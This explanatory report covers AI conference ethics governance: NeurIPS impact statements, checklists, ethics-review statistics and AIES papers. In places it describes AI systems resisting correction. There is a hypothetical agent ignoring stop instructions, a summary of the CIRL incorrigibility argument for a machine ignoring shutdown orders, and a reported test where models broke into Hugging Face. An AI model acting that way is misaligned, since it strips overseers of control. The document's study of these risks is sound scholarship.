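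An earlier British experiment with nanoscientists had discouraging results. A funding body required grant applicants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few wrote about the environment, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor hazards, such as laboratory accidents. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who had brought in specialists from other disciplines dealt with larger effects more fully. AI researchers who are unsure what to write may likewise choose a familiar problem, such as biased data, over an unfamiliar one, such as a system that resists correction.

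Prunkl and colleagues concluded from a 2015 dispute at an ACM networking conference that reviewers also struggle to enforce standards on which their field has not agreed. Researchers had studied internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge. After a long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. AI researchers in 2020 were far from agreeing on how seriously to take superintelligence, so reviewers would have had even more trouble deciding what a statement should include about it.

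People who worried about catastrophic risk took part in the debate over the rule. Five of the six members of Prunkl's team listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation, and Stuart Russell helped organise the workshop *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* at the 2020 conference (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020). But Prunkl and colleagues mostly examined how to get honest and informed statements on any subject, and did not propose that authors address catastrophic risk in particular.

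### The arguments over the rule

Computer scientists usually have no training in predicting social effects. Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that nobody would ask an ethicist to add a passage on whether a computer can work out some definition of fairness in practice. Asking computer scientists to write about ethics may suggest that ethics is easy. But authors know better than anyone what their method can do and where it fails, and experts on society need that information. Authors could sensibly describe abilities and failures and leave others to work out the consequences. For example, researchers testing an AI agent could report that it ignored an instruction to stop in 3 out of 100 tests. This would be useful to people who study loss of control, and the researchers would not need a theory of how society might respond.

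Many researchers also argue that nobody can foresee the uses of basic research. Hecht and colleagues replied that researchers already predict uses whenever they promise benefits to a funder, and that anyone who can imagine the benefits can try to imagine the harms. They added that it had been obvious for years that self-driving cars would threaten drivers' jobs. This reply works well for cars, whose purpose is clear from the start, but less well for general methods. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation. It would have been unreasonable to expect the transformer's inventors to write a paragraph about models that break into servers. At most, they could have said which further abilities would make their method dangerous.

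Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to copy stock phrases, but thought even these would be better than silence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) thought the effort would be counterproductive if statements became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Stock phrases do harm mainly when readers take them as a sign that someone has checked the work. NeurIPS made copying easier by supplying phrases, and most authors who answered a survey had spent less than two hours on their statements. Clearer instructions might not have helped, because Prunkl and colleagues warned that very detailed guidance also leads to stock answers.

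Authors also wrote these statements at submission, after they had finished the research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published the objection that this is too late to change direction. The rule could still influence an author's next project, as Hecht hoped, but one year was too short to find out whether it did.

The hardest problem to solve may be that authors have reasons to stress good news. Prunkl and colleagues noted that companies might want to protect their commercial interests or avoid legal liability, and that researchers may therefore choose to discuss minor risks that do not threaten their employer. If an employee wrote that a product might escape human control, journalists and regulators could quote the statement. Authors also had little to gain from candour, since NeurIPS offered no reward for a good statement.

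Prunkl and colleagues suggested awarding prizes for good statements, including outside experts among the reviewers, and possibly rejecting papers with unsatisfactory statements. These incentives could conflict. If reviewers flag a paper because it honestly discusses misuse, careful authors will learn to leave that discussion out. Prizes avoid this problem, but they would probably go to only a few papers.

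### From the statement to the checklist

The 2021 programme chairs dropped the compulsory broader impact section and announced the paper checklist in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They had taken into account a survey of authors, views from the 2020 workshop and similar efforts elsewhere. They explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it.

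One question on the checklist was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could no longer answer by describing benefits, which had been the easiest way to satisfy the 2020 rule without mentioning harm.

In 2020 authors had unlimited space for their statements, but from 2021 any discussion of harms counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for anything, so a paragraph on misuse took space they could have used for another experiment. Authors could also spread their discussion across the paper, which Ashurst and colleagues noted made it harder to study. Some still wrote separate statements, and *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) analysed 231 of them.

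### ICML's ready-made sentence and the rules in 2026

ICML later adopted its own impact statement, with standard wording that authors may copy. Authors who use it state that their paper aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight. This is more honest than the 2020 NeurIPS sentence, in which authors said their work had no foreseeable consequences. It also saves thousands of authors from repeating that machine learning can be biased or put people out of work.

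The ICML wording has a drawback for catastrophic risk. Many catastrophic scenarios come from general progress in AI, to which nearly every paper contributes a little. If each group of authors decides that such a danger isn't specific to its paper, all can reasonably use the ready-made sentence and none will discuss the danger. Readers also can't tell whether authors considered the question and found nothing special or pasted the sentence without thinking.

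ICML expects more from papers with an obvious connection to harm. Its 2026 guidance calls for a thoughtful discussion of risks in papers on applications that directly affect human rights, such as weapons. BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*, a summary by an outside website, listed impact statements separately from the eight pages allowed for the main paper.

NeurIPS still uses the checklist. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), a paper submitted around May 2026, reproduces the instructions. Under these instructions, NeurIPS rejects any submission that lacks a checklist without reviewing it. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add one or two sentences of justification. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. "N/A" can mean either that a question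 does not apply or that the information is not available. On a question about harm, readers therefore need the justification to tell whether an author is confident that a method is harmless or does not know.

The closest recent evidence on how authors fill in such forms comes from computational linguistics. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics use a checklist largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the checklists of 1,809 papers from the main track of EMNLP 2025, a leading conference in the field. Authors complied more with the questions on reproducibility than with those on ethics and effects on society, and more than half did not address the question about the risks of their work. The study attributed this partly to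 the form, which gave authors no incentive to reflect on future uses. To the researchers' knowledge, respondents knew that their answers would become public, so publicity alone was apparently not enough to make most of them discuss risks.

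## How ethics review works at NeurIPS and what it has decided

Impact statements and checklists record what authors think about the risks of their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS began ethics review, in which people other than the authors examine those risks and recommend changes. By 2024 reviewers were flagging about one submission in 18 for ethical concerns, but the chairs' reports mention only a handful of rejections on ethical grounds. Most of the concerns were about bias, privacy and data.

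### A paper's route through the 2026 process

Suppose researchers submit a paper on software that recognises people by the way they walk. They trained it on footage from cameras at a university. Under the rules for 2026, the paper would go through these steps:

1. A technical reviewer notices that the authors don't explain whether the people in the footage agreed to take part, and flags the paper on the review form. The area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, can also flag it.
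2. The conference assigns the paper to ethics reviewers, who volunteered through an open call. NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to take up to five papers, mainly during two weeks in July, with an emergency period until 13 August for late requests.
3. The ethics reviewers assess the paper against the code of ethics. In this case they would probably concentrate on consent, privacy and surveillance.
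4. They describe the risks and recommend ways to reduce them, such as giving the footage only to researchers who accept conditions on its use. The authors see the comments without the reviewers' names and can reply.
5. The technical reviewers and the area chair consider the comments along with the paper's scientific merits. The programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds alone, but the ethics reviewers cannot.

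NeurIPS reserves this kind of rejection for "extreme cases", and its call for ethics reviewers describes them as submissions that "grossly violated" the code. It doesn't define either phrase. The walking paper would be at serious risk of rejection if it had used footage of people who refused consent, but probably not if it had only failed to describe how consent was obtained. NeurIPS says that in past cases, authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

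Ethical concerns can also count against a paper without an ethics review. Technical reviewers score each paper from 1 to 6, and the 2026 handbook gives "unaddressed ethical considerations" as one reason for a 1. A reviewer could give a paper that score without flagging it for ethics review. If the area chair then rejected the paper, it would not appear in counts of papers rejected on ethical grounds, so those counts are a minimum.

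Outsiders see little of the process. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged submissions, and authors of accepted papers decide whether to publish their ethics reviews.

### What the code covers

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023 after several years of work on guidelines. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) argued that researchers can often minimise harm by practical means, such as better documentation and more careful release of models and datasets. Much of the code is advice of this kind.

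| Part of the code | Headings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People who take part in research | Fair wages; research involving human participants | Pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage |
| Data | Privacy; consent; deprecated datasets; copyright; representative evaluation | Don't use a dataset its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it |
| Effects on society | Safety; security; discrimination; surveillance; deception and harassment; environment; human rights; bias and fairness | Don't use surveillance to predict race or sexuality |
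| Reducing harm | Documentation; licences; secure storage; responsible release; access for outside scrutiny; reproducibility; legal compliance | Tell the owners of a system about a security weakness under their disclosure procedures |

The safety entry bans research meant to "increase the lethality of weapons systems" and also covers foreseeable harm from a technology's "direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". Under the security entry, researchers should consider whether applications could "cause serious accidents when deployed in real world environments" and take concrete steps against such risks. The surveillance entry rules out any use that would "endanger individual well-being".

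No entry in the code mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. An ethics reviewer could still object to a paper on a system that resists shutdown by citing "side effects" or "serious accidents". But authors only have to consider foreseeable situations, and researchers disagree about whether loss of control is one. Nothing in the code would remind reviewers to consider it. The code's reading list goes slightly further. It includes an overview of AI safety and a paper on the dual use of AI in drug discovery, meaning its potential to be used for good or for harm. That paper describes the experiment with toxic molecules that Conitzer and Russell cited in AAAI's 2025 report.

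The advice on release is probably the most useful part of the code for dangerous capabilities. Under it, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. But in other entries, NeurIPS wants authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and to give outsiders access to material such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). For a dangerous model, authors may be unable to provide both the safeguards and this openness, and the code doesn't specify which takes priority.

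### The record from 2020 to 2024

The table uses figures from the chairs' reports and the conference's fact sheets.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Received ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected after ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | Not reported | Not reported | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
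| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, chaired the 2020 ethics review pilot. The organisers sent flagged papers to ethics advisers only if their technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers qualified, about 0.14% of the 9,467 submissions counted in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The advisers had more power than ethics reviewers have now. Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that a flagged paper's acceptance depended on the advisers' positive assessment.

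In 2021 the organisers sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers whatever their technical quality. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as educational and says that researchers who submitted weak papers could also benefit from the advice. This makes the two years hard to compare. Four rejections out of 13 papers look much harsher than one out of 250, but most of the 250 would have failed on technical grounds anyway. NeurIPS accepted only 16% of the flagged papers, or about 42. Eight of those had to meet ethical conditions first, and all did.

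The programme chairs rejected the remaining paper because its authors couldn't realistically make the required changes before the deadline for final versions. Bengio and colleagues don't say what the paper was about. The figures leave out a new track for datasets and benchmarks, which the organisers added to the process late. Reviewers flagged 10 papers in that track, and one was rejected partly for ethical concerns.

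Two counts of the papers flagged for ethics review in 2022 conflict. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 in a table marked as preliminary. Removing mistaken flags can't explain the whole difference, because the datasets count rose.

Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical problems in 31 of the 81 datasets papers. They called 25 of these serious and considered another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's chairs made the final decisions. The 2023 report and the 2024 fact sheet show how often people raised concerns, but not what the conference did about them.

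NeurIPS took the lower rate of flagging in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The evidence for this was weak, because the rate in the main track had barely changed, from 3.5% to 3.2%. That was also the first year reviewers had to name at least one area of concern when flagging a paper, which would discourage casual flags. The rate then rose to 5.5% in 2024, according to NeurIPS (2024), which by the same reasoning would mean that researchers were taking ethics less seriously. Changes in the form, the instructions and the reviewers probably affect the rate at least as much as changes in the research.

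The workload has grown with the number of flags. Giving two ethics reviews to each of the 958 papers flagged in 2024 would have taken 1,916 reviews. The 377 ethics reviewers could have written at most 1,885, since the call for volunteers set a maximum of five papers each (NeurIPS, 2024).

### The concerns behind the flags

These are the numbers of main-track papers flagged under each heading. Reviewers could choose more than one.

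| Concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
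| Failure to comply with the code of ethics | No such heading | No such heading | 53 |

The share of flagged papers that were flagged for discrimination rose from 13% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, or about 2.4 times. NeurIPS reported that the share had nearly tripled, but it had mistakenly divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total. Part of the rise may come from a new requirement that reviewers name a concern, since in 2022 they flagged 80 papers without naming one.

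As at ICML, none of the headings is for catastrophic risk. Such a concern would probably go under inappropriate applications, which also covers police profiling, so we can't tell from the counts whether anyone raised one. NeurIPS uses the heading to find ethics reviewers with suitable expertise. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers listed discrimination, bias or fairness among their specialities, and 47 listed inappropriate applications. NeurIPS didn't ask whether they knew about biological weapons or systems that resist control.

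The problems Bengio and colleagues found most often included too little thought about fake images and voices, careless handling of personal data, poor treatment of paid annotators, and the use of withdrawn datasets. Their example closest to large-scale harm was research on attacking publicly deployed AI systems, where the researchers hadn't properly warned the organisation concerned before publication.

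Many flags were mistakes. In about 35% of the 2021 papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented. The 2022 form didn't let reviewers explain a flag in their own words, so ethics reviewers sometimes had to guess what the problem was. The chairs read 115 main-track papers that had no specific concern attached and found no apparent issue in 103.

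### What authors and ethics reviewers wrote in 2021

NeurIPS published all the ethics reviews of accepted papers in 2021, which made an outside study possible. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read all 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers, for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022). The ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, stayed private, so the study covers about a fifth of the papers that had ethics reviews and leaves out most of the rejected ones.

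The team also studied authors' statements about harm, which could now appear anywhere in a paper. A program searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and "broader impact". It found statements in 768 papers, or 33%, and the team analysed a random sample of 231. To check for statements the program had missed, the team read only 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found none. If one in ten of those papers had contained a statement, a sample of 12 would still have included none of them 28% of the time.

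Liu and colleagues looked at whether authors seemed to think they could do anything about the harms they described, and who they thought should. Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five (2%) the authors had carried one out. Authors passed responsibility on in several ways:

- In 33 statements (14%), they described malicious people who might misuse the work, often to make fake videos or spy on others.
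- Some left the harms to practitioners, who were to use the method with "caution" or "care". They rarely explained what this involved.
- Others wrote that their paper shared the problems of its whole subfield and added no new ones.
- Some left the problem to future research.

Passing responsibility on to practitioners can be reasonable, since a hospital knows its patients much better than the inventors of a general method do. But practitioners can't act on a warning to be careful unless they know where the method fails.

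A few statements discussed society-wide dangers. Liu and colleagues mention one that warned of help with biochemical weapons, alongside more familiar worries about misuse. Another discussed AI agents whose goals differ from people's, and suggested using human preference data to adjust them before release. Liu and colleagues don't report how many statements raised either subject.

About 70% of the ethics reviews raised questions of ethical judgement, such as bias, questionable datasets, privacy and surveillance, and environmental costs. Another 22% dealt with compliance, such as whether an ethics board had approved an experiment. Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing it in six. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in 49 reviews, and asked for steps toward reducing one in 26. One reviewer told authors that they didn't have to "fix" the concerns but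 should explain how these affected the value of their model.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public ethics reviews, or 58%, and Liu and colleagues found that those who replied were always open to at least some of the suggestions. Across all 452 ethics reviews that year, Bengio and colleagues counted replies to only 31%. Authors could already see their technical scores when the ethics reviews arrived, so those expecting a rejection may not have bothered to reply. Those expecting acceptance had good reason to be polite, and agreeing to add a paragraph took little work.

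### The Tiny Images case

One public case from 2021 led to a more substantial change. It involved a paper that used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset of small pictures that MIT researchers had gathered automatically from the web. They had withdrawn it in 2020 after others found racist and sexist labels in it. The people in the photographs had also never agreed to be included.

Papers that used withdrawn datasets reached ethics review if a technical reviewer recognised the dataset and flagged the paper, or if the chairs found the dataset's name when they searched submissions. The chairs ran this search late in the process because reviewers had missed some cases.

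The ethics reviewer recommended removing the dataset. According to Liu and colleagues, the authors promised to replace it and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier method, published at ICLR in 2021, had done so. This helps explain how a withdrawn dataset stays in use. Researchers need to test a new method on the same data as older ones to show that it is better, so each paper that uses the dataset gives the next one a reason to use it too.

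The recorded discussion ends with the authors' promise to make changes. NeurIPS checked for those changes only if it had accepted the paper conditionally. Otherwise it relied on the authors' word, though anyone could compare the published paper with the discussion.

No public case in the study is as clear an example for dangerous capabilities. The nearest ones concern attacks on AI models. In one, the authors agreed that the dangers of copying someone else's model were "very real" and promised to discuss them and suggest ways to reduce them. In another, an ethics reviewer recommended removing an example attack. In a third, according to Liu and colleagues, the ethics reviewer thought the paper should ideally include a defence against the privacy attack it demonstrated, but was willing to accept a fuller discussion of possible protections. These cases show that reviewers can ask authors to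 withhold details or develop a defence, and both requests would also make sense for research with catastrophic potential.

### How other conferences do it

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes several ways to organise ethics review. Ordinary reviewers can do it, which is simple but relies on people without special training. Senior area chairs could also do it, and they have more experience but little time. A separate committee, which NeurIPS uses, can include philosophers and security specialists, but it sees only the papers that someone flags and may delay decisions.

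Computational linguistics conferences also send flagged papers to ethics review, but with more filtering. At the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a written reason for every flag, and the ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the chairs wrote that reviewers had flagged 391 papers for the main conference and that 75 needed full review. The reported outcomes were one paper with no issue, 24 with minor issues, 27 with major issues and four recommended rejections. This filtering saves a lot of work, but a chair who wrongly dismisses a flag can keep a real problem from reaching the ethics reviewers.

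NAACL, the association's North American conference, had tried ethics review in 2021. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, reported that its ethics committee received about 150 papers. The conference accepted seven conditionally and eventually rejected one of them. Most of the conditions in NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) were requests for authors to clarify how they had treated human subjects. A reviewer can check that, unlike a prediction of what a method will lead to in ten years. NAACL (2021) acknowledged that it couldn't predict and prevent every harm.

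ICLR's chairs screened 190 flagged papers in 2023, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). ICML's reviewers also flag papers under predefined categories. AAAI has a code of ethics, but the code doesn't show how often the conference applies it to papers, so AAAI's practice can't be compared with these figures.

### Objections and replies

Ethics reviews, like impact statements, come after authors have finished the research, and the paper is often already online. A reviewer can't obtain consent from people whose photographs are already in a dataset, but authors can still decide whether to release the data or the model and on what terms. Review can also affect later projects. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started internal ethics reviews, citing NeurIPS as an impetus. Such reviews can influence whether a project goes ahead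 at all, and Stanford's takes place at the funding stage. For irreversible dangers, this earlier check is far more useful than advice on a finished paper. It is less clear whether conference review changes what authors do next. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* pointed out that earlier studies had looked at single years or at ethical practice in general and hadn't addressed that question.

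Reviewers also disagree, so a paper's treatment depends partly on luck. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one technical reviewer. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised any issue. Bengio and colleagues responded that nobody should expect perfect agreement, and recommended better guidance and training. Inconsistent reviewing does less harm when it leads to advice than when it leads to rejection, which is a good reason to keep rejections rare, but it does more harm when every reviewer misses a serious problem.

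The chairs tried to catch such papers with keyword searches for subjects like facial recognition. These searches work well for known problems with distinctive names, but they would work less well for catastrophic risk. Many papers that mention loss of control are about preventing it, while a paper on making AI agents better at long tasks may not contain any words that a search would flag.

As with impact statements, a review of one paper can't capture a danger that thousands of papers produce together. This objection matters most for catastrophic risk, but ethics reviewers had trouble with shared problems even in ordinary cases. In 14 of the 96 reviews, they treated an issue as part of a larger one in the field. One wrote that the ethical issues in an image-generation paper came entirely from its general topic, not its specific advances. Another thought that one paper's authors shouldn't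 have to answer for the use of established datasets.

When an ethical problem is common to a whole field, it is fair for reviewers not to blame one paper's authors for it. But authors had also used this reason to leave such problems to their subfield, and if reviewers accept it, nobody deals with them. Some reviewers compromised. One accepted that privacy problems came from a general technique but still asked the authors to explain how those problems applied to their own use of health data.

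NeurIPS removed much of the pressure to keep using withdrawn datasets, such as Tiny Images, by listing them and telling all authors to avoid them. No single team could end the use of Tiny Images, because each needed to compare its results with earlier ones. The conference could also require every paper on a certain type of AI agent to report the same safety tests, and then examine the results across hundreds of papers. This would be harder, because researchers would first have to agree on which agents to test and which results should worry them, whereas a withdrawn dataset already has a name and a known fault.

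## What the AI, Ethics, and Society conference has published

In 2018 AAAI and ACM started the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) for people who study the effects of AI. The first meeting opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence, but judging by their titles, no more than five of its 60 papers dealt with catastrophic risk. A later study found that researchers on AI safety and on AI ethics mostly co-author papers within their own field, though it did not test whether AIES had changed that.

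### Organisers, money and calls for papers

ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) announced the conference in September 2017. The call for papers in ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) listed twelve topics, including fairness, the workforce, law, "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". The four programme chairs were Francesca Rossi for AI, Jason Furman (formerly President Obama's chief economist) for jobs, Gary Marchant for law and Huw Price for philosophy.

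*1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective in an ACM newsletter, reports that registration sold out at over 300 people. The conference accepted 61 of 162 submissions (38%), according to ACM's page for the *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. The page gives no acceptance figures for later conferences.

The programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2018), lists six sponsors. Two of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, work on catastrophic risk. The sponsors' money supported doctoral students, speakers and social events, and lowered the registration fee. The opening panel was on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", and the speakers included Peter Stone, whose AI100 report had called a race of superhuman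 robots probably impossible.

The table compares that conference with the ninth, using AIES's call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), and the sponsors listed on its website, *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026).

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | New Orleans, February, just before AAAI's main conference | Malmö, Sweden, October |
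| Sponsors | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, DeepMind, Future of Life Institute, IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University | Google, IBM |
| Topics in the call | 12 | 30 under five headings (one appears twice) |
| Topics closest to loss of control | "Human-level AI"; "Controlling AI" | "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" |
| Maximum length | 6 pages, plus 1 for references | 10 pages, plus references |
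| Publisher of the proceedings | ACM | AAAI |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. Human-level AI is no longer on the list of topics, and most of the new topics concern power, labour, law and the environment. The organisers now especially encourage papers grounded in real deployments and institutions. That wording would have discouraged most research on loss of control in 2018, when hardly any system in use could act by itself. It discourages less of that research in 2026, because companies now sell AI agents.

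The invited talks changed focus before the call for papers did. Two years after the panel on superhuman intelligence, the keynotes listed in dblp's *AIES 2020* covered personal data, economic development, race, responsible technology and machines that judge people.

Unlike NeurIPS in 2020, AIES doesn't require authors to write about the harms of their own work. They may use one extra page in total for statements on ethical considerations, their own background and adverse impacts.

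### What the titles of 2018 show

The 2018 programme lists 60 papers, excluding student abstracts, while ACM counts 61 as accepted. Sorting them by title alone gives a rough picture of their topics.

| Subject, judging by the title | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, fairness or discrimination | 11 | 18% |
| Privacy | 3 | 5% |
| Probably catastrophic risk | 2 | 3% |
| Possibly catastrophic risk | 3 | 5% |
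| Everything else | 41 | 68% |

The two probable papers are on systems that resist correction and on an AI race. The three possible ones are on regulating AI accidents, on AI strategy, and on value alignment and the rights of service robots. The largest group includes papers on moral decisions by machines, explanations, self-driving cars and legal liability. A paper may discuss catastrophe at length without mentioning it in the title, and another reader might classify several papers differently. One year can't show a trend. Even if the count missed half the papers on catastrophic risk, such papers would still be a small minority at a conference that had explicitly asked for them.

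### Three papers from the first conference

Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" is about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). CIRL is a version of the Asilomar participants' idea that a machine has a reason to obey an order to stop if it is unsure what people want.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if people want it and minus 50 if they don't, and a machine assigns a 90% probability to their wanting it. The plan's expected value is 4 points, so the machine starts. If people order it to stop only when they don't want the plan, the machine infers from an order that continuing would lose 50 points, and it stops. But if a programming error has made the machine certain that people want the plan, an order can't change that estimate. The machine still expects 10 points for continuing and none for stopping, so it ignores the order. Its obedience depends on its uncertainty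 about what people want, which its designers may have removed by mistake without knowing it.

"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning", by Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell, was about a problem in existing products. In adversarial learning, engineers train two models against each other. For instance, one model might predict whether applicants will repay a loan, while a second predicts each applicant's sex from the first model's output. The engineers reward the first model for accurate predictions and penalise it when the second model is accurate. If the second model does no better than chance, the first model's predictions no longer reveal an applicant's sex. A bank can check this on its own records, but it still has to decide whether it wants this kind of fairness, because equal approval rates, for example, can conflict with equal error rates.

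Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh shared the best paper award for "An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks". They assessed the dangers of describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage, asked how researchers should respond, and discussed more cooperative ways to develop AI. Describing it as a race can do damage even when there is no race. If two laboratories each plan three months of safety tests and one hears that it is in a race, it may skip the tests and release its system early. The other then has a real competitor and a reason to skip its own tests.

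This argument depends on how much talk of a race affects behaviour. If the laboratories are already competing for customers and staff, softer language won't slow them much, and officials who believe it may fail to prepare for a real race. Researchers have the most influence early, before anyone has much invested in winning. The argument applies as much to rushed products as to rushed superintelligence, so the paper is hard to classify as near-term or long-term.

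### The argument over "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper at the third AIES, argued that these two labels mix up several questions. They gave the example of a definition under which near-term issues are those that society already faces, while long-term issues are those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. The first half of the definition is about time and the second is about technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each of them a matter of degree:

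- capabilities: whether the AI involved exists now or would be much more advanced;
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future;
- certainty: whether people understand the issue well or have to speculate;
- extremity: whether a researcher considers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

They thought the first two dimensions were different meanings of "near-term" and "long-term", and the other two were motives for choosing a subject. The table applies the dimensions to four cases, including one from 2026.

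| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software scores women lower | Current | Immediate | High | Moderate |
| A government uses face recognition to suppress opposition for decades | Current | Immediate and distant | Medium | High |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test | Current | Immediate | High, since it happened | Moderate |
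| A future system resists every attempt to shut it down | Much more advanced | Probably distant | Low | Very high |

The usual labels fit the first and last cases but not the other two. On all four dimensions, the break-in resembles the hiring software more than the future system. Yet it was a loss of control, which people usually call a long-term concern, so a researcher who ignored long-term issues on principle might have overlooked something current models could do. In the face recognition case, the technology is ordinary and only the consequences are long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels had led researchers to neglect cases of this kind, and they placed most of their own work in this area.

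Prunkl and Whittlestone also used the dimensions to analyze a dispute about superintelligence. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, a member of both AAAI panels, argued that it was no threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's case for worrying did not assume it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now. Other disputes are about moral questions that no forecast could settle, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future generations.

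One objection is that the four dimensions tend to go together. Prunkl and Whittlestone conceded this, since anyone looking for the largest effects often has to speculate. If nearly all research belongs to one of the two familiar clusters, the short labels leave out little. They did not count how many papers fell in between, so their claim about neglected work depends on their own knowledge of the field. Their scheme is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

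A summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* welcomed the distinctions but accidentally illustrated the problem by changing one of the paper's long-term concerns from "race dynamics and power relations" to "race relations, and power dynamics". Prunkl and Whittlestone almost certainly meant competition to build AI.

### How AIES differs from FAccT

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) also began in 2018. Its subject is narrower than that of AIES, and from the start it attracted more work on how technology affects particular groups of people. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) analysed 526 papers from the two conferences' first four years, about 319 of them from AIES. Two people independently read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of most papers and agreed closely.

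The readers called a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing technology, particular people or a specific setting, and abstract if it relied on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical definitions. They also recorded whether each paper discussed unequal effects on different groups.

| | AIES 2018 | AIES 2021 | FAccT 2018 | FAccT 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38% | 64% | 56% | 54% |
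| No mention of unequal effects | 70% | 34% | 12% | 22% |

The FAccT figures for 2018 come from only about 16 papers. Even so, AIES clearly moved towards FAccT. Birhane and colleagues welcomed this because they wanted AI ethics to start from the experience of people whom AI has harmed. They cited threats from superintelligence as an example of hypothetical questions that can distract from existing harms.

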